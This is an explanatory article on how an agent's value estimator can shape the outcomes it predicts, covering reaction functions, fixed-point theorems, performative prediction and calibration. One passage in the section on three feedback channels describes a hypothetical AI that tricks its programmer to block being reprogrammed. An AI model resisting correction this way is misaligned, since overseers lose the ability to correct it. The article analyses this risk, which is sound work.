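# Fixed points in world models that include the agent's own value estimator

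## How a value estimator comes to predict itself

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Many agents have a component that scores how well things are likely to go from the present situation onwards, and they use that score to choose what to do. A chess program scores positions this way, and planning software might score projects. Because the score affects the agent's actions, and those actions affect the outcome, the score partly determines whether it turns out to be right. A score that is still right after this effect is included is a fixed point, which in mathematics means a value that a function maps to itself. The theory of such scores draws on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), the statistics of forecasting and philosophical work about rational belief.

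### The parts of the agent

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each possible next action. The goal enters as a reward, a number that arrives at every step. Add up the rewards from now on, usually counting later ones for less, and you have the return:

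G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a situation s under a policy π is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from there, in symbols V_π(s) = E_π[G | s].

The agent must estimate this average from experience, and the part that does so is the value estimator. In a program that learns noughts and crosses, the estimator can be a table with one entry per position for the chance of winning from there. Entries for undecided positions might start at 0.5, and after a move the program shifts the entry for the earlier position slightly towards the entry for the later one. Larger agents use a neural network instead of a table. In both cases, training scores the estimate against a target, which is the quantity it ought to match.

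The subscript π matters because a situation has a value only under some policy. If the policy never changes, V_π(s) stays the same whatever the estimator outputs. But an agent usually uses its value estimates to choose actions (the noughts-and-crosses program mostly moves to the position with the highest entry), so changing the estimates changes the policy, and with it the target.

The remaining part is the world model, the agent's representation of how its surroundings behave. People use the term loosely, but Zhu defines it as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A model of the atmosphere used for weather forecasting leaves out nearly everything else about the planet, and a world model may likewise omit whatever does not help the agent predict or choose. Can it omit the agent's own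 value estimator?

### The estimator inside the world model

Some agents have no explicit world model and simply learn what works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that even these agents must have learned an accurate predictive model of their environment if they pursue many different goals, including goals that take several steps, and perform within a bounded amount of the best possible. Someone who knows the goals and watches the agent's choices can reconstruct the model from them. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal requires, the error in the reconstruction shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden state and randomness, and to agents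 with less general abilities.

The original theorem treats the environment as separate from the agent, so it does not put the agent into its own model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what changes when the agent is part of the world it models. Someone playing a video game can ignore their own brain, because it is not in the game. A robot in a room cannot ignore itself, because it is made of the same kinds of parts as the room and can reason about those parts and alter them. It is also smaller than the world around it, so it cannot hold a detailed model of the whole.

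Together, these points give a reason to expect the world model to include the estimator. Suppose the agent must forecast how a two-year project will go. The outcome depends on what the agent does in month ten, which depends on the value its estimator assigns to the project by then. A world model that omits the estimator will get month ten wrong whenever the estimates change in an unusual way. So a world model broad enough to forecast the agent's own future needs some representation of the estimator, even if it is only a rough generalisation such as "I drop projects that look hopeless". This argument shows only that such a representation is useful, and an agent with narrow, brief tasks can do without one. Adult humans do have a model of their own value function (the usual technical name for a value estimator), but Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain,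 thinks that a simple fish probably doesn't, and says the same of very young children.

Byrnes also distinguishes the estimator from the world model's representation of it, just as an arm is distinct from the brain's representation of the arm. The estimator and the world model learn from different signals. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a value function that guesses how good or bad each thought or plan will be, and that learns from the signals of good and bad the agent actually receives over its life. The world model learns by predicting what happens. An agent can therefore hold a false belief about its own estimator, much as people misjudge what they will want next year, and correcting that belief does not change the estimator.

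A rival proposal puts the value function inside the world model, as one of the hidden variables the model uses to explain its observations. Byrnes objects that some mechanism must then connect this variable to decisions, and asks how that mechanism would find the right variable and what would happen if the model didn't contain one. The proposal's defender had no settled answer, but guessed that much of the relevant structure is hard-wired and pointed out that a mind contains at most an estimate of value. There are therefore three quantities to distinguish: the true value V_π(s), the estimator's output for it, and the world model's prediction of that output.

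It is less clear whether a very capable agent's estimator would come to rely on the world model's representation of the agent's values. One reader of Byrnes argued that it would, because the estimator is crude, while the world model generalises further and can reason abstractly about what the agent's goals are and which plan serves them. If the world model's judgements predict later reward better than the estimator does on its own, training should push the estimator towards copying them. The agent would then optimise goals that exist as beliefs in its world model, and the estimator would only pass them on.

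Byrnes accepts that a concept such as "this has high expected utility" can acquire a high score, and that an agent in which it did would act on its explicit calculations. But Byrnes denies that the content of those calculations could be independent of reward. People who declared their utility to be the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons would feel no desire to increase it. The estimator also never stops learning. For example, a lifelong jazz lover who becomes depressed puts on some jazz, finds no pleasure in it, and stops expecting any while the mood lasts. In response, the reader gave up one of the proposed mechanisms but still held that the impressive long-range planning of very reflective people relies on the world model's estimates.

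Byrnes's argument seems stronger as long as reward keeps arriving and is relevant to what is being estimated. Reward for plans whose results are many years away arrives late or never, so the correction is weak. It also matters what the estimator copies. If it copies a forecast of outcomes, reward will expose any error, but a forecast of the estimator's own output comes true when the estimator copies it, whatever number it contains.

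In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes classifies the agent discussed here as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learned critic evaluates what the agent might do and a separate model predicts the consequences. He considers it closer to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than to large language models. This account may not apply to systems without a separate critic and model, but the feedback from estimate to outcome could still occur in them, because it requires only a number and someone or something that responds to it.

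### Three ways an estimate changes its target

A value estimator most directly comes to predict itself when the agent acts on its estimates. The agent computes a high estimate, invests in the plan, and succeeds partly because it invested. The estimator itself doesn't have to change. The response to an estimate can also come from someone other than the agent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money.

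Estimates also shape the data later used to retrain the estimator. An agent that scores a certain type of project low will seldom start one, and will put little effort into those it does start. The records will then contain few such projects, most of them failures. An estimator that fits those records will score the type low again, even though nobody has found out what a serious attempt would achieve. This effect appears in the next version of the estimator, after the project is over. Some training methods feed estimates back more directly, by including them in the training target. In the noughts-and-crosses table, for example, each entry moves towards another entry.

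Finally, an estimate can influence whether and how someone edits the estimator or the goal that it serves. People who see absurdly optimistic forecasts will fix the software. The agent may also influence the edit. Byrnes describes an AI whose goal is to cure cancer and whose programmer opens a laptop to reprogram it. The AI gives a low score to the thought of allowing this, because the reprogrammed AI would not cure cancer, and a high score to the thought of tricking the programmer, which it then acts on. The estimate of how well things would go after the edit therefore helps determine whether the edit happens. Edits to the goal raise a difficulty that action and retraining do not, because they change what counts as things going well, which makes it unclear which goal the earlier estimate should have used.

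### The reaction function

The same notation describes all three channels. Let v be the estimator's output, and let g(v) be the expected target once v has had its effects. The map g is called the reaction function, and a fixed point, or self-consistent estimate, is a v for which g(v) = v. For ordinary forecasts g is constant. The probability of rain tomorrow is the same whatever the forecaster announces, so there is one right answer. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same construction for probability forecasts, with a function from an expert's prediction to what the expert believes given that prediction. In their set-up the expert knows this function and the person who commissioned the forecast does not, which describes many real cases fairly well.

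Take an estimator that reports the probability v that a project succeeds. (If success brings a reward of 1 and failure 0, with no discounting, this probability is the value.) The team works harder the higher v is, and the true probability of success is

g(v) = 0.2 + 0.6v.

A project succeeds one time in five if the estimator reports 0, and four times in five if it reports 1. Suppose the developers fitted the estimator to old projects that nobody believed in. It reports 0.2, which was accurate for those projects. But the team reads the report and puts in a little effort, which raises the probability of success to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The report was too low because the team used it. Revising it to 0.32 would still leave it too low, since the probability would then rise to 0.392. An optimistic report of 0.9 would be too high, because the resulting success rate is 0.74.

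A report v is still accurate after its own effects if v = 0.2 + 0.6v. Then 0.4v = 0.2, so the only accurate report is v = 0.5. The true value minus the report is g(v) − v = 0.4(0.5 − v), so reports below 0.5 are too low and reports above it are too high, by four tenths of their distance from 0.5.

The number of fixed points depends on the reaction function. If confidence leads to complacency, so that g(v) = 0.8 − 0.6v, there is again a single fixed point at 0.5. If half-hearted work achieves very little, say g(v) = v², there are two, at 0 and 1, so forecasts of certain failure and certain success both come true. If g(v) = v, as when an estimator copies a forecast of its own output, every number is a fixed point and any report would be accurate.

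The bank run is a less artificial case with several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues let the probability of a run, given a published forecast p, be

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which equals p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Publish 0.3, and depositors relax a little, so that the true probability is about 0.25. Publish 0.8, and they take fright, and it is about 0.82. With the same bank and the same depositors, a forecast of a 10 per cent chance is accurate if the newspaper prints it, and so is a forecast of 90 per cent.

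Real estimators output a number for every situation the agent might meet, so v stands for a long list of numbers and g turns one list into another. The definition of a fixed point is unchanged.

A report of 1 would help the project more than the self-consistent report of 0.5, because it would raise the chances of success to 0.8 instead of 0.5. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* explains how a report can be useful and still be a bad estimate, in reply to a puzzle by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In the puzzle, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her, while ten more children wait in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she could believe that no child was in front of her, all ten would be sure to come out, and she could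 be certain, and right, about each of them, though wrong about the first. Konek and Levinstein answer that the act of adopting a belief should be judged by its results, but the belief itself by how well it fits the world, and that a belief is no better for making the world easier to describe. By these standards, a report of 1 is an excellent act on the project's behalf but an estimate that is 0.2 too high.

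A report is a fixed point if it fits the world as it is after the report is made. Oesterheld and colleagues defend this standard on practical grounds, because nobody can draw a useful conclusion from a forecast that may be far from the probability it brings about. They do not claim that the standard covers everything one could want, and they would ideally want a powerful forecasting system not to take its influence on the world into account.

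The project is an easy case because it has only one self-consistent estimate, which a line of algebra finds. In general, a fixed point may not exist. If the team worked hard only when the report was below 0.5, and the probability of success was 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they didn't, no report would come true. Where a fixed point does exist, training still has to reach it, usually from a record of outcomes and without access to g. Where there are several, the estimator's starting value may be all that determines which one it reaches. A self-consistent estimate can also be a bad one to use. The 90 per cent forecast of a bank run is accurate, but publishing it probably causes the bank to fail.

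## When a self-consistent estimate exists

### The dispute over public predictions

Economists were already arguing about self-referring forecasts in the 1920s, when the Harvard Economic Service was publishing curves meant to predict business conditions. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped found game theory, dismissed those curves in a 1928 book. He thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns the forecasters were looking for, but his other objection would apply even to a simple economy. He claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive next year. Farmers plant more of it, and wheat is cheap. If the forecaster foresees this and announces a low price instead, farmers plant less, and wheat is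 expensive.

Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there. Holmes should therefore get off at an earlier station, but Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Morgenstern called this an insoluble paradox and thought it became worse with more than two people.

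Two 1954 papers answered the argument, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on a commodity market and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the reasoning they share. Let P be the price the forecaster announces and p = R(P) the price that results, where R is a reaction function. If R is continuous and bounded, there is a price P* with R(P*) = P*, so announcing P* brings about exactly that price. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social forecasting is private prediction, which means forecasting what will happen if the people concerned never hear the forecast.

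Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem concerns whether a correct announcement exists, and one can exist even if a forecaster's repeated corrections never converge. Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting the announcement will eventually arrive at a correct one, provided the corrections converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Suppose that announcing v produces the outcome g(v) = 1 − v. A forecaster who starts with 0.2 and then always announces the last outcome will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, even though 0.5 is correct and could have been announced at the start.

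### From one number to many

When the estimate v is a single number between 0 and 1, a fixed point exists if the expected target g(v) also always lies between 0 and 1 and g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. To prove this, let h(v) = g(v) − v. At v = 0, h equals g(0), which cannot be negative. At v = 1, it equals g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because h is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that h(v) = 0 for some v from 0 to 1. At that value g(v) = v, so the estimate is a fixed point.

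The lowest possible estimate cannot be too high and the highest cannot be too low, so if the actual value changes continuously with the estimate, some estimate in that range must be correct. Morgenstern's farmers will respond to a very high wheat price forecast by driving the actual price below it, and to a very low one by driving the price above it, so a correct forecast exists between the two.

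Brouwer's theorem, which dates from about 1910, extends the result to lists of numbers. Every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex subset of n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the value estimator is a table with n entries, each entry is one coordinate. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. All possible tables therefore fill an n-dimensional box, which is compact and convex. The reaction function maps this box to itself, because an average of returns cannot lie outside the range of the returns.

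The theorem requires each condition. If an agent does not discount, and its extra confidence always leads it to earn one unit more than it estimated, then g(v) = v + 1 and no finite estimate is right. The theorem fails here because the set of possible estimates is unbounded. If a forecaster refuses to report certainty and g(v) = (1 + v)/2, the only fixed point is v = 1, the endpoint that the forecaster has excluded. Convexity fails if the forecaster may say only "yes" (1) or "no" (0). If people then always do the opposite, both answers are wrong, and the correct answer may lie among the probabilities in between.

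The dispute over Simon's proof was largely about continuity. Barrow (1998) argued in a letter, *In short*, that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. This is true of a single voter, who must pick one candidate, but the objection is weaker for averages. If each of 10,000 voters becomes slightly more likely to switch sides as the published figure rises, the expected vote share changes smoothly even though every vote is all or nothing. A forecast of the expected share can therefore be exactly right, and if the voters decide independently, the actual share will typically be within about half a percentage point of it.

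Another critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argued that the hard part of Simon's proof is sociological, not mathematical. That seems correct, since the mathematics takes a few lines, while the assumption that people respond to forecasts in a stable and continuous way needs evidence. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

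Reactions often jump because somebody applies a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off. An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value does something similar. When one entry in the noughts-and-crosses table overtakes another, even slightly, the program switches moves, and the chance of winning from the earlier position may change abruptly. If g never decreases, a correct estimate still exists despite the jumps, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, but a downward jump can leave the agent without one.

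### Filling in the jump

The team that works hard only when the report is below 0.5 has a reaction function of this kind, which drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at the threshold. On a graph, the function is a horizontal line at 0.8 up to the threshold and another at 0.2 from there on. The diagonal, where the target equals the estimate, passes through the gap between the two lines, so no estimate is self-consistent.

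Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem deals with such gaps. It applies to set-valued maps, which assign to each estimate v a set φ(v) of possible targets instead of a single target. A fixed point of such a map is an estimate that belongs to its own set, v ∈ φ(v). The theorem guarantees that one exists if the domain is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of n-dimensional space, every φ(v) is a non-empty, closed, convex subset of that domain, and φ has a closed graph.

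A graph is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. In the team's case, the points (0.49, 0.8), (0.499, 0.8), (0.4999, 0.8) and so on lie on the graph and approach (0.5, 0.8), so φ(0.5) must include 0.8 as well as its original value, 0.2. Convexity then requires it to include everything between them, which makes φ(0.5) the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. This interval contains 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point. If φ(0.5) contained only 0.2 and 0.8, every condition except convexity would hold and there would be no fixed point. The requirement that the sets be non-empty rules out leaving 0.5 without any target. The conditions on the domain serve the same purpose as in Brouwer's theorem, and a closed graph already makes each φ(v) closed.

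For a report of 0.5 to come true, the team would have to work hard exactly half the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A team that is indifferent at that report might do so, but one that follows its rule exactly will not, and then the fixed point exists only in the filled-in graph. More realistically, the team perceives the report with a little noise. Its average response then changes steeply but continuously, say from 0.8 at a report of 0.499 to 0.2 at a report of 0.501, and Brouwer's theorem applies directly. Kakutani's theorem can be proved this way, by replacing the set-valued map with ever closer continuous approximations and taking a limit of their fixed points.

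Holmes and Moriarty fit the same pattern. Let v be a public forecast of the probability that Holmes travels to Dover, and suppose that capture is equally bad at either station. If v is above one half, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off early, so the true probability is 0; if v is below one half, it is 1. If we allow every probability from 0 to 1 when v is exactly one half, then one half is a fixed point, where Moriarty has no reason to prefer either station and Holmes can toss a coin. As Kiruta notes in *Kakutani theorem*, Kakutani showed that his theorem implies the minimax principle for finite games. John Nash later used the theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, and the proof that reflective oracles exist also uses it. Morgenstern himself later accepted this kind of solution. He returned to the Holmes example in *The Theory of Games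 and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with John von Neumann. According to Friedman, he regarded that book as a natural outgrowth of the one in which he had declared forecasting impossible.

### A forecast that is always one point off

In the team's case somebody else randomises. The forecaster can do it instead, as an example of Perdomo's shows. An event either happens or does not, and its probability after a forecast p is

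g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

There is no fixed point, because every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point. The resulting probability is 0.51 when the forecast is 0.5, and drops to 0.49 when the forecast is just above 0.5. If φ(0.5) is instead defined as the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, then 0.5 is a fixed point in Kakutani's sense, but the probability is still 0.51 when a forecaster announces 0.5.

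Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces 0.5 on heads and 0.501 on tails. The event then happens with probability 0.51 after heads and 0.491 after tails. The average forecast and the average probability of the event are both 0.5005, so the forecaster is right on average even though each announcement is wrong.

Being right on average is a weak standard, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. Perdomo therefore uses a stronger one called multicalibration. Let x stand for the known features of a case, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others, for example by counting only the cases in which the forecast was high. A forecaster is multicalibrated to within ε for a collection C of tests if

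|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where the outcomes are those that occur after the forecasts have had their effects. If C contains only the constant test c = 1, this is the guarantee that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani considered. With more tests it becomes harder to satisfy. A forecaster who passes a rich enough collection produces forecasts that nobody using those tests can fault, and an observer might conclude that the forecasts have no influence at all.

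The randomised forecast does well by this standard. If the two announcements are 0.5 and 0.5 + α, the weighted error is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)), which shrinks to zero as α does if the test is continuous in p. But if a test gives weight +1 to announcements of exactly 0.5 and −1 to all others, the weighted error is 0.01 however small α is, because the test separates the forecasts that were too low from those that were too high. When reactions are discontinuous, forecasts can therefore be calibrated only if the tests cannot distinguish forecasts that are arbitrarily close together.

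### Learning a calibrated forecast

The forecaster in the 1954 papers has to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera calls this requirement stringent and points out that a correct announcement might exist without any forecaster ever knowing it. Perdomo proves that calibration does not require this knowledge. A forecaster can learn to be calibrated by making forecasts and recording what happens. The function g can have jumps anywhere, and outcomes only have to lie within known bounds.

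The proof starts from online prediction, which looks like a harder problem. In each round, a learner commits to a rule for turning features into a forecast, and an opponent who knows the rule then chooses the case and its outcome. Algorithms exist that keep the sum of the weighted errors c(x, p)(y − p) small over T rounds for every test c in C, whatever the opponent does. The bound on this sum, called the regret, grows more slowly than T, so the average weighted error per round goes to zero. A world that reacts to forecasts according to a fixed function is a special case of such an opponent, so the guarantee covers it without further assumptions.

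One of these algorithms, K29, starts each round by computing a sum S(p) for every candidate forecast p between 0 and 1. S(p) adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from cases similar to the current one with forecasts close to p. If S(1) is positive or zero, past forecasts of this kind were too low on balance, and the algorithm forecasts 1. If S(0) is negative or zero, they were too high, and it forecasts 0. Otherwise S has opposite signs at 0 and 1, and the algorithm finds a p at which S(p) = 0 and forecasts that. Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot push the accumulated error further in the same direction, so the accumulated error grows only like the square root of the number of rounds.

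The search succeeds because of the intermediate value theorem, which also proves that a continuous g has a fixed point. But here the continuous function is S, which depends on the similarity measure the designer chooses for the algorithm. The reaction function need not be continuous.

The remaining step turns the sequence of forecasts into a single predictor, and is called online-to-batch conversion. Run the algorithm for n rounds in the real world and store the n rules that it used. To forecast a new case, pick one of the stored rules at random and apply it. The expected error of this mixture is the average of the expected errors of the stored rules, each in the conditions that its own forecasts create. Chance can make the recorded errors differ from the expected ones, but a standard inequality limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted error is at most

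Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

for every test in C, where |C| is the number of tests. For K29 and a finite collection of continuous tests, the regret is at most √(n|C|). The whole bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that four times as many forecasts halve it. No method can improve on that rate in general, because even estimating the bias of an ordinary coin from n tosses is no faster. With 100 tests, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a million forecasts, the bound comes to about 0.02. With ten thousand forecasts it is about 0.2, which is too loose to be of much use, although the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

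Two features of the theorem limit its use to an agent. First, the guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the stored rules, not to the final rule alone, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps only its latest estimator, as agents normally do. Second, Perdomo assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of its own case, and that the features of the cases come from a fixed distribution. This fits a patient whose predicted risk changes the treatment but not the medical history. It also fits an estimator that scores separate projects, as long as the scores don't change which projects come up. It doesn't fit an agent whose estimates steer it into different situations, such as the noughts-and-crosses program, whose entries determine which positions it sees next.

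### The price of calibration

In the jump example, calibration substantially reduces accuracy. Perdomo measures accuracy by the squared loss, the average of (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss is better, and each forecast is scored on the outcomes it produces.

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Average error | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
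| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 or just above, at random | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.25 |

The randomised forecast is almost perfectly calibrated, yet its loss is about the worst possible in this example. Its forecasts are all close to 1/2, and announcing them makes the event happen about half the time. They explain none of the variation in the outcomes, because they are practically the same whether the event happens or not. A forecaster who always announces 1 is wrong by one percentage point and has a loss of 0.01. Switching to the randomised forecast removes almost all of that calibration error but raises the loss about 25-fold, to roughly 0.25. Perdomo proves more generally that multicalibration for suitable tests implies performative stability (the predictor already fits the data its own use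 produces). The example shows how far such a predictor can be from performative optimality (the lowest loss once every predictor is judged on its own data).

The example is artificial because its reaction function follows the forecast almost all the way from 0 to 1, and few real events respond so strongly to forecasts. When forecasts have little influence, there is much less to gain by choosing among them. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same low loss, but the event almost never happens after the first and almost always happens after the second. If the event is the success of a project or the failure of a bank, that difference matters far more than the squared loss, so a low loss does not mean that a forecast is a good one to make.

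### What existence leaves open

Neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's gives the number of fixed points. With a single estimate v, the slope of the reaction function g gives some indication. If g is continuous and never increases, g(v) − v falls steadily and can cross zero only once, so there is exactly one correct estimate. If g rises, there may be many, as in the bank run with its three self-consistent forecasts. Palacio-Vera traces the difference to two kinds of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, the 1954 conclusion that public prediction is possible wherever private prediction is holds only if a significant proportion of people are hermits. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a correct public prediction is possible even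 where no correct private one is, provided people fully believe the forecaster.

The theorems also don't give a practical way to find a fixed point. For a single estimate and a continuous g that one can evaluate, repeatedly halving the interval works well. One computes g(0.5), checks whether it is above or below 0.5, and keeps the half that must contain a fixed point. After ten such steps, the remaining interval is less than a thousandth wide. No comparable method is known when the estimate is a long list of numbers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable predictor is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many strategies, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the predictor. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such an equilibrium,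 and most researchers expect that none exists.

The reduction by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that even weak feedback can make a fixed point hard to find. Let T be any continuous function whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the reaction function be g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x) for a small λ > 0. The two functions have the same fixed points, because g(x) = x exactly when T(x) = x. But g moves each list of numbers x only a small part of the way towards T(x), so it can magnify the difference between two lists by a factor only slightly above 1. Simple retraining is certain to converge when this factor is below 1, but the problem can already be intractable when it is just above 1, depending on the precision required. They also proved that any algorithm that gets information about the problem only by refitting the predictor may need exponentially many refits.

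Perdomo's efficient algorithm is consistent with this result because it solves a different problem. He lets the predictor randomise, requires it only to pass a chosen set of tests, and assumes that each outcome depends only on the forecast for that case. Anagnostides and colleagues look for one fixed list of parameters, and the data can depend on the entire list. A value estimator whose entries jointly determine the agent's behaviour is closer to their problem.

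A fixed point may be useless, because the theorems depend on the shape of the reaction function, not on what the target measures. If g(v) = v², for example, a team that trusts the self-consistent report of 0 will abandon a project it could have completed.

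## Retraining until the estimate stops changing

Developers seldom know the reaction function, so they cannot solve g(v) = v directly. Instead, they can retrain repeatedly by using the estimator, collecting the outcomes, and refitting the estimator to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and worked out when it converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

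### Stable and optimal predictors

Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictor, which may be a single number, the entries of a table or the weights of a neural network. Using the predictor θ produces data with distribution D(θ), where D is called the distribution map. The distribution map is more general than the reaction function g because it covers changes in which cases come up as well as in how they turn out. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent's policy determines which situations it learns from.

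A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on a data point z. Its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated risk minimization takes the data that the current predictor θₜ produced, treats them as fixed, and chooses the best fit:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A predictor is performatively stable if refitting it on the data produced by its own use returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. Testing for stability means comparing the predictor with its rivals on the same data, while testing for optimality means scoring each rival on the data that rival would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is therefore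 much easier to certify. Checking it takes one round of use and one refit, but certifying optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other predictor.

For a single estimate v and the squared loss (y − v)², the best fit to a set of outcomes y is their average. With enough data, a refit therefore replaces v with g(v), and the stable estimates are exactly the fixed points of g. In the project example, where g(v) = 0.2 + 0.6v, an estimator that starts at 0 goes through the values

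0, 0.2, 0.32, 0.392, 0.435, 0.461, …

Each refit leaves six tenths of the previous distance from 0.5, so after ten refits the estimate is only about 0.003 too low.

### Why weak feedback makes retraining converge

The estimate converges because the slope of g, 0.6, is below 1. A model with many parameters has no single slope, so Perdomo and colleagues use a ratio of three constants instead.

Sensitivity L means that two predictors a distance r apart produce distributions at most Lr apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Smoothness β means that if a data point moves by r, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most βr. Strong convexity with constant α means that the loss curves upwards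 everywhere at least as much as a parabola whose second derivative is α, so at a distance r from the minimum, the gradient's magnitude is at least αr.

Let ρ = Lβ/α. By the theorem, if ρ < 1, there is exactly one stable predictor, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. After t refits, the distance to the stable predictor is at most ρᵗ times the original distance.

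To see why, take two predictors θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the results of refitting each to its own data. The two sets of data differ by at most L‖θ − θ′‖, so at any given parameters the two average gradients differ by at most βL‖θ − θ′‖. At G(θ′) the gradient on the data from θ′ is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit to those data. At the same point, the gradient on the data from θ can therefore be no larger than βL‖θ − θ′‖. But those data have their own minimum at G(θ), so by strong convexity this gradient is at least α times the distance from G(θ′) to G(θ). Combining the two bounds gives

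‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (Lβ/α)‖θ − θ′‖ = ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

(The gradient need not be zero at a minimum on the edge of the permitted range, but a similar argument works.) Each refit therefore shrinks the distance between any two predictors to at most ρ times its previous value. This makes refitting a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated refitting converges to it.

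With squared loss, α and β are both 2, so ρ equals L, which is 0.6 for the project team. Getting within δ of the stable point takes at most log(d₀/δ)/(1 − ρ) refits, where d₀ is the starting distance. For getting from 0.5 away to 0.01 away, this bound is about ten refits at ρ = 0.6 and nearly 400 at ρ = 0.99. If each refit has to wait for a batch of two-year projects to finish, ten refits take twenty years.

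Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrains a credit model while applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines. The theorem covered only the weakest of the four responses they tried, but in a version of the simulation with two features, retraining still converged when the response was 2,500 times as strong. It oscillated at four times that strength. The theorem has to hold for the worst data consistent with its constants, so on an actual problem retraining can converge well beyond the theorem's limit.

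### When an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs each of its assumptions, by constructing a case for each in which retraining never settles.

Suppose first that the loss is convex but not strongly convex, such as yθ with θ between −1 and 1, and that the outcome y always equals Lθ. The only stable point is θ = 0. If θ starts slightly above 0, y is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Refitting to that value makes y negative, so the next refit chooses θ = 1, and the predictor keeps jumping between the two ends. This happens however small L is, because the loss has no curvature and even a tiny change in the data can move the predictor from one end to the other.

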